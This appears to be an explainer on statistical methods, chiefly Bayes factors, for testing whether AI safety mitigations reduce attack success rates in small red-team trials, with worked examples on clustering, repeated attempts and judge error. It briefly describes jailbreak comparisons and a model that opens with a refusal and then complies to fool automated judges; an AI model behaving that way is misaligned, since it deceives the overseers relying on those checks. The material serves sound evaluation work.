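# Testing AI safety mitigations with Bayes factors when red-team samples are small

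## What a red-team trial measures and what a Bayes factor says

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out what harm an attacker could get it to cause. The attacker may be a person who persuades a chatbot to do something it should refuse, or a program that rewrites a request until the system complies with some version. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 such exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 used automated ones.

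When attacks succeed, the developer usually adds a mitigation. A mitigation is any change to a model or system meant to make harmful behaviour rarer, such as more safety training, a filter on requests or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). The usual measure of whether a mitigation worked is the attack success rate, the share of attack trials that a judge counts as having produced the harmful behaviour. The judge can be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that researchers routinely use these rates to claim that a mitigation improved safety, and argue that the evidence often does not support the claim.

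### Two arms

The natural design is the one that medicine uses for a new drug. The red team attacks the system without the mitigation and the system with it, and compares the two rates. Each of these conditions is called an arm. An invented trial will serve as the example throughout:

| Arm | Attacks | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mitigation | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| With the mitigation | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |

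The table fully describes these eighty attacks, but the developer cares about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical drug trial in which 40% of the control patients and 65% of the treated patients survive for three years. Those percentages estimate survival rates in a wider population of patients, and a claim that the drug is better is a claim about those underlying rates. Red teaming likewise estimates underlying attack success rates, which we call p1 without the mitigation and p2 with it. The red-team trial gives estimates of 0.30 for p1 and 0.125 for p2, and we need to work out what we can infer about the underlying rates from them.

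Comparing the arms makes sense only if they differ in nothing but the mitigation, which can be hard to arrange. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, keeping the attacking model and method the same and varying only the initial instructions. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher attack success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower ones. A team that edits its instructions between the first arm and the second is therefore testing the new instructions along with the mitigation, and cannot separate their effects.

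The judge can cause the same trouble. Suppose that a judge recognises a share TPR of the truly harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones. If the true rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show, the rate one should expect to observe is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on the two systems, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. This 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and it is nearly as large as the 17.5-point drop in the invented trial. A mitigation that changes how the model words its refusals could plausibly produce such a gap. The statistics below assume the counts are correct, so they do not protect against this.

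### Why the samples are small

Not all red-team samples are small. Automated attacks on a chatbot can number in the tens of thousands, as in the Feffer experiment, and then sampling error is rarely the main worry. Human attackers produce far fewer. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty participants worked in 45-minute sessions and made 82 attack attempts, with an average of 6.7 exchanges per attack. Those 15 hours of work, which participants said took high effort and was frustrating, produced about as many attacks as the invented trial has in its two arms together. Of the 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous, so the attack success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

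Tests of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools, are small because they are expensive to run. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, the model GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The exercise measured capability and had no mitigation arm. A mitigation test on the same simulation would cost twice as much, because it would need the same runs both with and without the mitigation. Shorter runs would be cheaper but would measure something different, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that limits the cost of an evaluation by continuing it where uncertainty is high and stopping it where the estimates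 are good enough.

Attacks can also be scarce. A team testing a defence against one narrow technique may know of only a few dozen attacks that have ever worked, and slightly rewording them adds prompts but little information.

### The likelihood of the data

To get from counts to underlying rates, one needs a model of how the counts come about. The standard choice is the binomial model, which treats each attack as an independent draw with the same chance p of success. (What has to be true of a trial for this to hold is a question of its own.) The probability of exactly y successes in n attacks is then

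P(y | n, p) = C(n, y) × p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y),

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the n attacks succeed.

In the arm without the mitigation, 12 of 40 attacks succeeded. The probability of exactly 12 successes would be 0.137 if p1 were 0.30, 0.044 if p1 were 0.20, and 0.005 if p1 were 0.50. When the data are fixed and the rate varies, the formula is called the likelihood. It is highest at the observed rate and falls off on both sides. The small-sample problem is that with 40 attacks the likelihood falls gently, so the data are almost equally probable under a fairly wide range of rates.

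For two arms, we multiply the two probabilities, assuming that the results in one arm don't influence those in the other. *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (Kelter, 2026) uses the same model for clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, with p1 for the control group and p2 for the treated group. In most drug trials a success is good for the patient, but here it means a successful attack, so a mitigation that works makes p2 smaller than p1.

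### Prior odds, Bayes factor, posterior odds

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The null hypothesis, H0, says that the mitigation changes nothing, so p1 = p2. The alternative, H1, says that it changes the rate, and has to say by how much. The Bayes factor is then

BF10 = P(data | H1) / P(data | H0).

A BF10 above 1 means the data were more probable under H1 than under H0, and a BF10 below 1 means the reverse. Some authors, including Kelter, report the inverse, BF01 = 1/BF10, so a small number in Kelter's tables is evidence against the null.

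The simplest hypotheses to compare are exact rates. Suppose that before the trial someone proposed that the mitigation halves the attack success rate, from 30% to 15%, and a sceptic proposed that the rate is 22.5% in both arms. Under the halving hypothesis, the probability of 12 successes in the first arm is 0.137 and the probability of 5 in the second is 0.169, so the probability of both results is 0.0231. Under the sceptic's hypothesis, the probabilities are 0.075 and 0.051, and their product is 0.0038. The data are therefore about 6.1 times as probable under the halving hypothesis as under the sceptic's.

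Now suppose the proposal had claimed a larger fall, from 40% to 5%. The same data give a Bayes factor of 0.52 relative to the same sceptical hypothesis, so they count slightly against the claim that the mitigation has that effect. I think this is the most useful feature of the method, although it may seem odd to people who are used to asking only whether there is an effect. A hypothesis that predicts a large effect should lose support when that prediction fails. In practice nobody knows the exact rates, so H1 assigns probability to a range of effect sizes, which changes the Bayes factor again.

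The Bayes factor alone does not give the probability that the mitigation works. For that one needs a starting point. The prior odds are the odds of H1 against H0 before the trial, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, put the connection in one line:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Someone who starts at even odds and sees a Bayes factor of 3 ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A factor of 10 would take the same person to 10 to 1, or 91%. Someone who has watched many mitigations fail may start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A factor of 3 then raises the probability only to 43%, and a factor of 10 raises it to 71%. The two people's probabilities differ before and after the trial, but they can agree on the factor if they accept the same H0 and H1, so it makes sense to report the factor itself and let readers apply their own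 prior odds.

Published red-team studies do not yet seem to test mitigations with Bayes factors. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses a Bayesian regression model of attack success across languages and attack techniques, but it reports a probability distribution for each effect rather than a Bayes factor. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) comes closer by treating a red-team result as a likelihood ratio that multiplies prior odds, though its hypotheses are about whether one system's risk is elevated or acceptable. One of Kaur's examples also applies directly to mitigations. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a risky system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failure shifts the odds ninefold towards acceptable. If it would succeed 90% of the time against both, a failure leaves the odds unchanged,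 so a high attack success rate does not show that a test is informative. The rest of the method has to come from general statistics and clinical trials.

### Words for the numbers

Harold Jeffreys, who developed the method in the 1930s, also suggested words to describe Bayes factors of different sizes. Kass and Raftery simplified his scale by combining two categories, then proposed their own.

| Evidence against H0 | Jeffreys, as simplified | Kass and Raftery |
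|---|---|---|
| Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 3 |
| Substantial (Jeffreys) or positive (Kass and Raftery) | 3.2 to 10 | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | 20 to 150 |
| Decisive (Jeffreys) or very strong (Kass and Raftery) | above 100 | above 150 |

These scales are conventions, and they differ. A factor of 15 is strong on one but only positive on the other. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a third scale, which treats values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong. The factor of 6.1 from the halving hypothesis is therefore substantial, positive or moderate, depending on the scale.

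Kass and Raftery call the categories a rough description of standards of evidence in science, and say the right standard may depend on the context. They cite an argument that forensic evidence should reach odds of at least 1,000 to 1 to settle a criminal case alone. A developer choosing between two cheap filters can accept much weaker evidence. If a wrong decision would release a dangerous system, a Bayes factor in the "strong" category is not much reason to stop testing.

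### How a p-value differs

Most published comparisons use a p-value instead. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. This probability includes outcomes that never happened, and calculating it doesn't require stating an effect size for the alternative. People often misread it as the probability that the null is true. In the paper's survey of 55 specialists in language processing, 86% expressed fair to complete confidence in interpreting p-values, but only a small percentage answered a basic question about them correctly. For the invented trial, a standard two-sided test of two proportions gives p = 0.056, just above the customary threshold of 0.05, so many reports would call the difference "not significant".

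With 40 attacks per arm, this test would miss a true fall from 30% to 12.5% about half the time, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the mitigation failed. Larger studies have the same problem with smaller effects. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which compared AI agents under different prompts, had about 252 trials per model and condition, enough to detect a difference four times in five only if it was at least 10 to 13 percentage points. Kass and Raftery describe biologists whose theory predicted that two proportions of mutant bacteria would be *equal*. The test did not reject equality, but the biologists needed a Bayes factor to measure how strongly the data supported it. A BF10 of 1/10 favors no effect over the effect described by H1, whereas a BF10 near 1 means that the trial was too small or too noisy to distinguish them.

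### The order of decisions

A team that wants to use a Bayes factor should settle six things, in order, before the first attack. The first is the trial unit, because counting prompts, conversations or week-long campaigns gives different totals for the same work. The second is the hypotheses, including the effect size expected under H1. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues urge researchers to choose the hypothesis before the statistical method, and here the hypotheses largely determine the third choice, how to compute the factor. The fourth is the direction of the claim, since "the rate changed" is also true of a mitigation that made things worse. The fifth is the sample size, which depends on all the earlier choices and on how large a factor the decision-maker would require. The last is the stopping rule, which determines whether the trial ends at 40 attacks per arm or the team may look at the results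 then and continue.

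## Deciding what counts as one trial

The binomial model treats the 40 attacks in each arm as independent draws from one pool. The attacks can vary in difficulty, because if a team picks each prompt independently and tries it once, easy and hard prompts average into a single attack success rate. The model fails when trials share something that affects the outcome, such as a template, an author or lessons from an earlier attempt. Forty such attacks may carry only as much information as twenty independent ones, or even one, and a Bayes factor computed from the raw count will then usually overstate the evidence.

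### From single responses to whole campaigns

A team has at least five units to choose from.

| Unit | What a success is | What two of them may share |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One sampled output is harmful | The prompt |
| Prompt | The prompt works, in one try or in a fixed number of tries | A template or wording |
| Attack family | Some variant of one technique works | Little, if the techniques really differ |
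| Attacker | One person succeeds within a session | Training, or tips passed around the team |
| Campaign | A whole adaptive effort reaches its goal | The operator, or notes from an earlier campaign |

Responses and prompts are different units to count, because language models choose their words partly at random and a prompt that fails once can succeed on the next try. Prompts also resemble one another, and 40 rewordings of one trick are closer to one attack than to 40 different ones. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticize popular sets of jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get a model past its safety training) for their highly repetitive structure, and list published evaluations that used as few as 40 of these prompts.

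Adaptive attacks are the extreme case. An expert tries a request, notices that the model half complied, builds the next request on that opening, and may get through on the hundredth attempt because of the 99 before it. Kaur therefore counts the whole effort as one trial, and says that counting adaptive probes as separate trials is the most likely way to misuse such statistics in the evaluator's favour. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

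Suppose an expert breaks the unprotected system on probe 20 and the protected one on probe 100. The success rate falls from 5% to 1% if each probe counts as a trial, but it is one out of one in both arms if each campaign does. The extra 80 probes matter because they make the attack more work, but the team should report them as a measure of effort. The expert has also practised on the first system before attacking the second, so it's better to use different people in the two arms or to randomise the order.

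What counts as one trial should depend on the claim the developer wants to make. If the claim is that the mitigation will hold up against techniques nobody has tried yet, each technique is one trial, so a thousand prompts from eight techniques give a sample size of eight. Larger units leave fewer trials, which is a problem when each one takes a week.

### Four prompts out of 328

A report can easily mix two units, as in a disclosure about Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. According to Kaur, the model card (the developer's public description of the model) covers a test with 328 held-out prompts, and in four cases the response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Per prompt, that is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

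But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. Kaur argues that a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because responses are what users receive, but nobody outside the company can determine that rate. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. Most prompts never did, so responses to the same prompt are not independent.

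In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur also found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the rates came with information about how similar the trials were.

### Clustered attacks and the design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. The design effect is the factor by which similarity among trials shrinks the information in a sample:

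design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. ρ is 0 when attacks from the same family are no more alike in outcome than attacks from different families, and 1 when all attacks in a family have the same outcome. The effective sample size is the total number of trials divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 40 attacks in each arm of the invented trial come from 8 families of 5, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and 40 / 2.2 is about 18, so each arm carries about as much information as 18 independent attacks. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. In one of Kaur's examples, clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal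 size.

Adding more variants of the same attacks increases the effective sample only up to a limit. With 50 attacks in each of the 8 families, the arm would have 400 attacks but an effective sample of about 25, and more variants could not raise it above 8 / 0.3, or about 27. Spreading the original 40 attacks over 20 families of 2 would do better, with an effective sample of 31.

Testers usually have to estimate the correlation from the data. Suppose the 12 successes without the mitigation fall across the eight families as 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. With five independent attacks per family and a 30% success rate, these counts would have a variance of about 5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.05. Their actual variance is 2.29, which gives an estimated design effect of 2.2. Chance alone would produce a ratio this high roughly one time in thirty, so the unevenness suggests that attacks within a family are correlated,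 but eight families are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Successes that bunch towards the end of a session are another warning sign, because the attacker may be learning.

The correction makes a large difference to the Bayes factor. The halving hypothesis beat the sceptic's by a factor of 6.1 when every attack counted as independent. If we shrink both arms by 2.2 and keep their observed rates, the factor drops to 2.3, which belongs in the weakest category of all three verbal scales. (This assumes that each arm has its own families. When the same attacks run on both systems, some of the shared difficulty cancels, and the analysis has to take the pairing into account.)

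### Modelling the families instead

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough approximation. The design effect describes the variance of the count, and a likelihood needs the whole distribution. The usual alternative is the beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own success rate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) sets it out for several responses per prompt, and it works the same way for several attacks per family. Each family draws a rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The attacks in that family then succeed or fail independently at that rate. The probability of y successes in a family of m attacks is

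P(y | m, a, b) = C(m, y) × B(y + a, m − y + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. The average success rate across families is a / (a + b), and the intra-cluster correlation is 1 / (a + b + 1).

An average of 30% with a correlation of 0.3 requires a = 0.7 and b = 1.63. With those values, 36% of families should show no successes in five attacks, compared with 17% under the binomial model. Three of the eight families above had no successes.

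To redo the Bayes factor, we also need family counts for the arm with the mitigation. Suppose its 5 successes are split across eight families as 3, 1, 1 and five zeros. Multiplying the beta-binomial probabilities of all sixteen families under each hypothesis, with the correlation fixed at 0.3, gives a Bayes factor of 2.2. The rough method gave 2.3, which is close enough here. It is less reliable when families differ in size or successes are very rare.

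In practice nobody knows that the correlation is 0.3, but a Bayesian analysis can give it a prior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), whose title refers to large-sample formulas based on the central limit theorem, does this in a few lines of code. The code draws 10,000 pairs of values from the prior, each consisting of an overall success rate and a number that controls how much clusters differ. It then weights each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts. The paper uses the weights to get an interval for the overall rate. Averaging the weights also gives an estimate of the probability of the data under the hypothesis, which is needed to calculate a Bayes factor.

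The beta-binomial is the simplest hierarchical model, meaning a model in which the rates of individual groups come from a shared distribution. The estimate for a small group also draws on data from the other groups, so a family with 2 successes in 2 attacks would get an estimated success rate well below 100%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical model to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions.

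Larger hierarchical models can account for several kinds of similarity at once. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. The researchers fitted four regression models to the successes and failures, and the one that performed best in cross-validation let participants differ in skill and shared information across tasks. A red-team analysis could use the same structure, with attackers in place of participants and attack families in place of tasks. The participatory red-teaming study with 20 people and 82 attempts is an obvious candidate, since each person made about four attempts. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 82 attempts would provide about as much information as 51 independent ones.

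Whether clustering matters also depends on what the result is meant to cover. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend regression models of this kind partly because they separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each item is. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from generalized accuracy, and notes that evaluators who take a plain average often fail to say which they mean. A developer who cares only about the eight families tested can treat them as fixed, so differences among families are not sampling error. The design effect is needed when the result is meant to generalise to other families.

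### When the attacker gets many tries

An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a prompt succeeds with probability θ on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. A mitigation that halves θ from 2% to 1% on every prompt halves the attack success rate when the attacker gets one try per prompt. With 100 tries the rate falls from 87% to 63%, and with 500 tries it is above 99% in both arms. All of these rates correctly describe the same mitigation, so a team has to choose N before it can say what p1 and p2 mean.

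Real prompts differ in θ, which makes it difficult to predict the result of many tries from a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tackle this with a method called SABER. It fits the beta-binomial model to a small number of attempts per prompt, then extrapolates. For large N, the share of prompts that have *not* yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), where a is the first parameter of the beta distribution. If a is small, many prompts have success rates near zero and the remaining ones give way slowly. SABER's main version starts from the success rate observed after n tries:

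estimated rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / N)^a.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. SABER's predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline, an 86.2% reduction in error. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 points and 89.6%, which don't match its results table.) The baseline estimated θ separately for each request, so if a request never succeeded in 100 attempts, the baseline estimated θ as zero and predicted that the request would never succeed.

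SABER's largest error was about 6 points, on a text-scrambling attack against GPT-4.1-mini. When scored by one of the judges, that attack had a lower single-try success rate than a rival attack but had overtaken it by 15 tries, so the choice of N can change a conclusion. When Feng and colleagues kept only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. At 100 attempts per request, that is still 4,000 attempts, so the method suits automated attacks that are easy to repeat. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an expert who adapts each attempt to the results of earlier ones.

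### Comparing the same rate in both arms

Some published comparisons mistakenly give one method more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared two jailbreak methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers sampled 392 responses to each prompt (8 at each of 49 settings) and picked the most promising one to judge. For the second, they generated a single response from the final version of each attack. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the gap may come largely from the number of tries.

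Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying rates are worth comparing for the claim at hand. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates are valid measurements of those underlying rates. Both conditions require the team to write down its threat model: the kinds of harmful request it cares about, what counts as success, and what the attacker may do. Comparing the 89% with the 31% is not conceptually coherent, and no sample size would fix that. Poorly chosen prompts can make the measurements invalid. For example, another study used ten prompts to test for violations of a policy on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would be a clear violation for only one of them.

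Mitigation tests have a version of the coherence problem, because red teams often develop attacks against the existing system, keep the ones that worked, and replay them once the mitigation is in place. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success rates on the cases used to develop an attack from success rates on new ones. A replay compares the first kind of rate on the old system with the second kind on the new system. If a prompt works half the time and the team kept it because it happened to work, it will fail half the time on replay even if the mitigation does nothing. The team should run every selected attack again on both systems. This keeps the lucky first result out of the count, although attacks tuned to the old system may still make the new one look safer than it is.

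Small technical differences can also change the results. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of chat format, numerical precision and filtering. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message.

### What an imperfect judge does to the rates

A judge that makes errors at the same rate in both arms biases the comparison in a predictable way. In the earlier formula for judge error, TPR is the judge's sensitivity and 1 − FPR is its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it correctly passes. Let these be 90% and 95%, and suppose the true attack success rates are 30% and 12.5%. The expected observed rates are then

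0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%

0.90 × 0.125 + 0.05 × 0.875 = 15.6%.

The first rate barely changes, because the missed successes and the false alarms nearly cancel. The second rises by about three points, because most outputs in that arm are harmless and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. The drop between the arms therefore shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.9. When the judge has the same error rates in both arms, the measured drop equals the true drop multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here, so a working mitigation looks weaker than it is.

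To recover the true rate, one can run the formula backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease testing:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If this judge had produced the 30% and 12.5% rates in the invented trial, the corrected rates would be 29.4% and 8.8%. The correction also divides the sampling error by 0.85, which widens the uncertainty. In small samples it can produce a negative rate, such as −2.9% for one flagged output in 40.

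*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the judge flagged nothing. Without independent human labels, its reported rate of 0% put no limit on the true rate, because either a safe system or a judge that misses everything can produce that result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator of the corrected estimate is close to zero and the estimate becomes unstable.

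We can include the judge's errors in the hypotheses instead of correcting the observed rates. This also avoids negative rates. Under the halving hypothesis, true rates of 30% and 15% become expected observed rates of 30.5% and 17.8%. The sceptic's 22.5% becomes 24.1%. The Bayes factor for the observed counts falls from 6.1 to 5.2. For these data, clustering weakens the evidence far more than an ordinary amount of judge error does.

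That calculation assumes the judge's error rates are known and equal in both arms, and both are strong assumptions. Teams have to estimate the rates from outputs that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers a useful template from a different field. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The researchers then repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time resampling whole papers to allow for clustering and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity. A red team could resample attack families in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that the judge's error rates on comments by AI reviewers carry over to comments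 by humans.

For a mitigation, the corresponding assumption is that the judge errs equally often on both systems, which there is good reason to doubt. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked automated judges against 596 human-labelled responses, then added harmless framing around harmful responses without changing the harmful text. The framing flipped the verdicts of general chat models used as judges between 57% and 100% of the time. A single refusal sentence at the start flipped between 39% and 88%. A mitigation that taught a model to open with a refusal and then comply anyway could therefore appear to work very well. To catch this, the team needs labelled outputs from both systems.

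*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that attacks which generate many candidates can accumulate false positives. If a judge has 95% specificity and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses to a prompt, so a perfectly safe system would seem to fail on nearly every prompt.

Newer methods combine a few human labels with many automated verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over all outputs and corrects it by the average difference between judge and human labels on a randomly chosen subset. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected verdicts produced too many false positives. For yes-or-no outcomes, better agreement between judge and humans reduced this excess but did not eliminate it. The accompanying software reports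 no results with fewer than 15 human labels, and its main comparison function requires at least 50 judged items to apply the correction.

An arm of 40 attacks falls short of that minimum, but for a trial of this size it is better to have people read all eighty outputs without knowing which system produced them. That takes an afternoon, or perhaps a day if the outputs are long. Some cases will still be ambiguous, as they were in the participatory study, so the team should write down how it will count them before anyone starts reading.

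## Stating the null and an alternative with an effect size

Computing a Bayes factor requires an H1 that assigns a probability to the red team's counts. "The mitigation lowers the rate" does not do this, because it is true whether the rate falls from 30% to 29.9% or to zero, and those two cases predict very different results from 40 attacks. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, regards working out what the alternative predicts as the part of the method that takes the most thought.

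### One arm and a known baseline

The arithmetic is simplest with one arm. Suppose the developer has attacked the old system so many times that nobody disputes its 30% attack success rate. The red team attacks only the system with the mitigation, and 5 of 40 attacks succeed. Kelter and Pawel (2025), in *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, study this design for phase II drug trials, where researchers compare a new drug's success rate with a fixed value.

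Let the alternative be that the mitigation halves the rate, so H0 is p2 = 0.30 and H1 is p2 = 0.15. There are 658,008 ways to choose which 5 of the 40 attacks succeed. The binomial formula then gives

P(data | H0) = 658,008 × 0.30^5 × 0.70^35 = 0.00606

P(data | H1) = 658,008 × 0.15^5 × 0.85^35 = 0.1692

BF10 = 0.1692 / 0.00606 = 27.9.

The number of combinations cancels in the division, so the Bayes factor is a product of one ratio per attack. Each successful attack is half as probable under H1, so it multiplies the factor by 0.5. Each failed attack is slightly more probable under H1, so it multiplies the factor by 0.85 / 0.70, or about 1.21. Together, the five successes multiply the factor by 1/32, and the 35 failures multiply it by about 894.

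The same halving claim had a Bayes factor of only 6.1 in the two-arm calculation, because the null hypothesis there allowed both results to come from a shared rate of 22.5%, whereas here it fixes the rate at 30%. A team whose only evidence about the baseline is 12 successes in 40 should not use the larger Bayes factor from this calculation.

With the same data, the Bayes factor is 2.6 if H1 is instead a 10% relative reduction, from 30% to 27%. The expected number of successes in 40 attacks is about 11 under H1 and 12 under the null, so a sample this small can barely distinguish the two hypotheses. Even if every attack had failed, the factor would have been only 5.4.

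If H1 is a 90% reduction, to a rate of 3%, the factor is 0.9. The null predicts 12 successes and the 90% claim predicts about one, and the red team saw five, so the two predictions were about equally poor. The factor therefore doesn't show that the mitigation probably does nothing. Because both factors share a null, dividing one by the other compares their alternatives directly, and the result is about 31 times as likely under a halving as under a 90% reduction. A vendor who had advertised a 90% reduction would have a product that works, but not as well as advertised.

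A report that gives "a Bayes factor of 27.9 that the mitigation works" leaves out an essential detail, the effect size in the alternative hypothesis. The factor of 27.9 measures the evidence for a halving over no change. No single factor measures the evidence for "an effect", because the data support some effect sizes strongly, some weakly and some not at all.

### Allowing for a range of effects

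Few people who expect a mitigation to halve the rate mean exactly 15%. An alternative can allow for this by spreading its probability over many rates. With a point null, the resulting Bayes factor is a weighted average of the factors for the exact rates:

BF10 = ∫ BF(p) × π(p) dp,

where BF(p) is the factor for the exact rate p and π(p) is the weight that H1 gives to that rate. The largest value of BF(p) for these data is 31, at the observed rate of 12.5%. No alternative of any shape can do better than that.

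Dienes describes three shapes for the weights. A uniform distribution gives every effect between two limits the same weight. A normal distribution peaks at the expected effect, and Dienes suggests a standard deviation of half that effect, which covers roughly zero to twice the expected effect. A half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve, peaks at zero and falls away in the predicted direction. Its standard deviation equals the expected effect, so it also reaches to about twice that effect, but it treats small effects as more plausible than large ones.

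Dienes often prefers the half-normal because it makes the alternative hard to distinguish from the null. If the Bayes factor is still large, the conclusion doesn't depend on a prior that favors the alternative. The half-normal is also a reasonable default for a mitigation, since modest improvements are probably more common than dramatic ones.

For an expected fall of 15 percentage points, the half-normal weights a fall of size d in proportion to exp(−d² / (2 × 0.15²)). We cut it off at 30 points, because the rate cannot fall below zero, and average the exact Bayes factors numerically.

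| Alternative | Probability of 5 successes in 40 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 27% (a 10% reduction) | 0.016 | 2.6 |
| Exactly 15% (a halving) | 0.169 | 27.9 |
| Exactly 3% (a 90% reduction) | 0.0055 | 0.9 |
| Normal, fall of 15 points, standard deviation 7.5 | 0.110 | 18.2 |
| Half-normal, scale 15 points | 0.077 | 12.7 |
| Flat from 0% to 30% | 0.081 | 13.3 |
| Flat from 0% to 100% | 0.024 | 4.0 |

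The last row needs no numerical work. A flat prior on the whole range makes every count from 0 to 40 equally probable, so 5 successes have probability 1/41, and dividing by 0.00606 gives 4.0. The factor is low because most of the prior is on rates above 30%, where the mitigation would have made things worse. Removing those rates raises the factor to 13.3. (Whether a team may remove them depends on whether its claim has a direction.)

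The range of effects that H1 covers usually matters more than the shape of the prior over that range. The three priors that cover falls of up to 30 points have quite different shapes, but they give Bayes factors of 12.7, 13.3 and 18.2. Dienes found the same pattern with an invented recognition test, in which the expected score was 10 points above chance and the observed score was 5 points above. The uniform prior gave a Bayes factor of 2.01, the normal 1.98 and the half-normal 2.75, and all three meant the researcher needed more data.

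### Differences, ratios and odds

"Halves the rate" is a statement about a ratio, and "a fall of 15 points" is a statement about a difference. They agree at a baseline of 30% and nowhere else. Medical statisticians call a rate a risk, and use three scales:

risk difference = p2 − p1

risk ratio = p2 / p1

odds ratio = [p2 / (1 − p2)] / [p1 / (1 − p1)].

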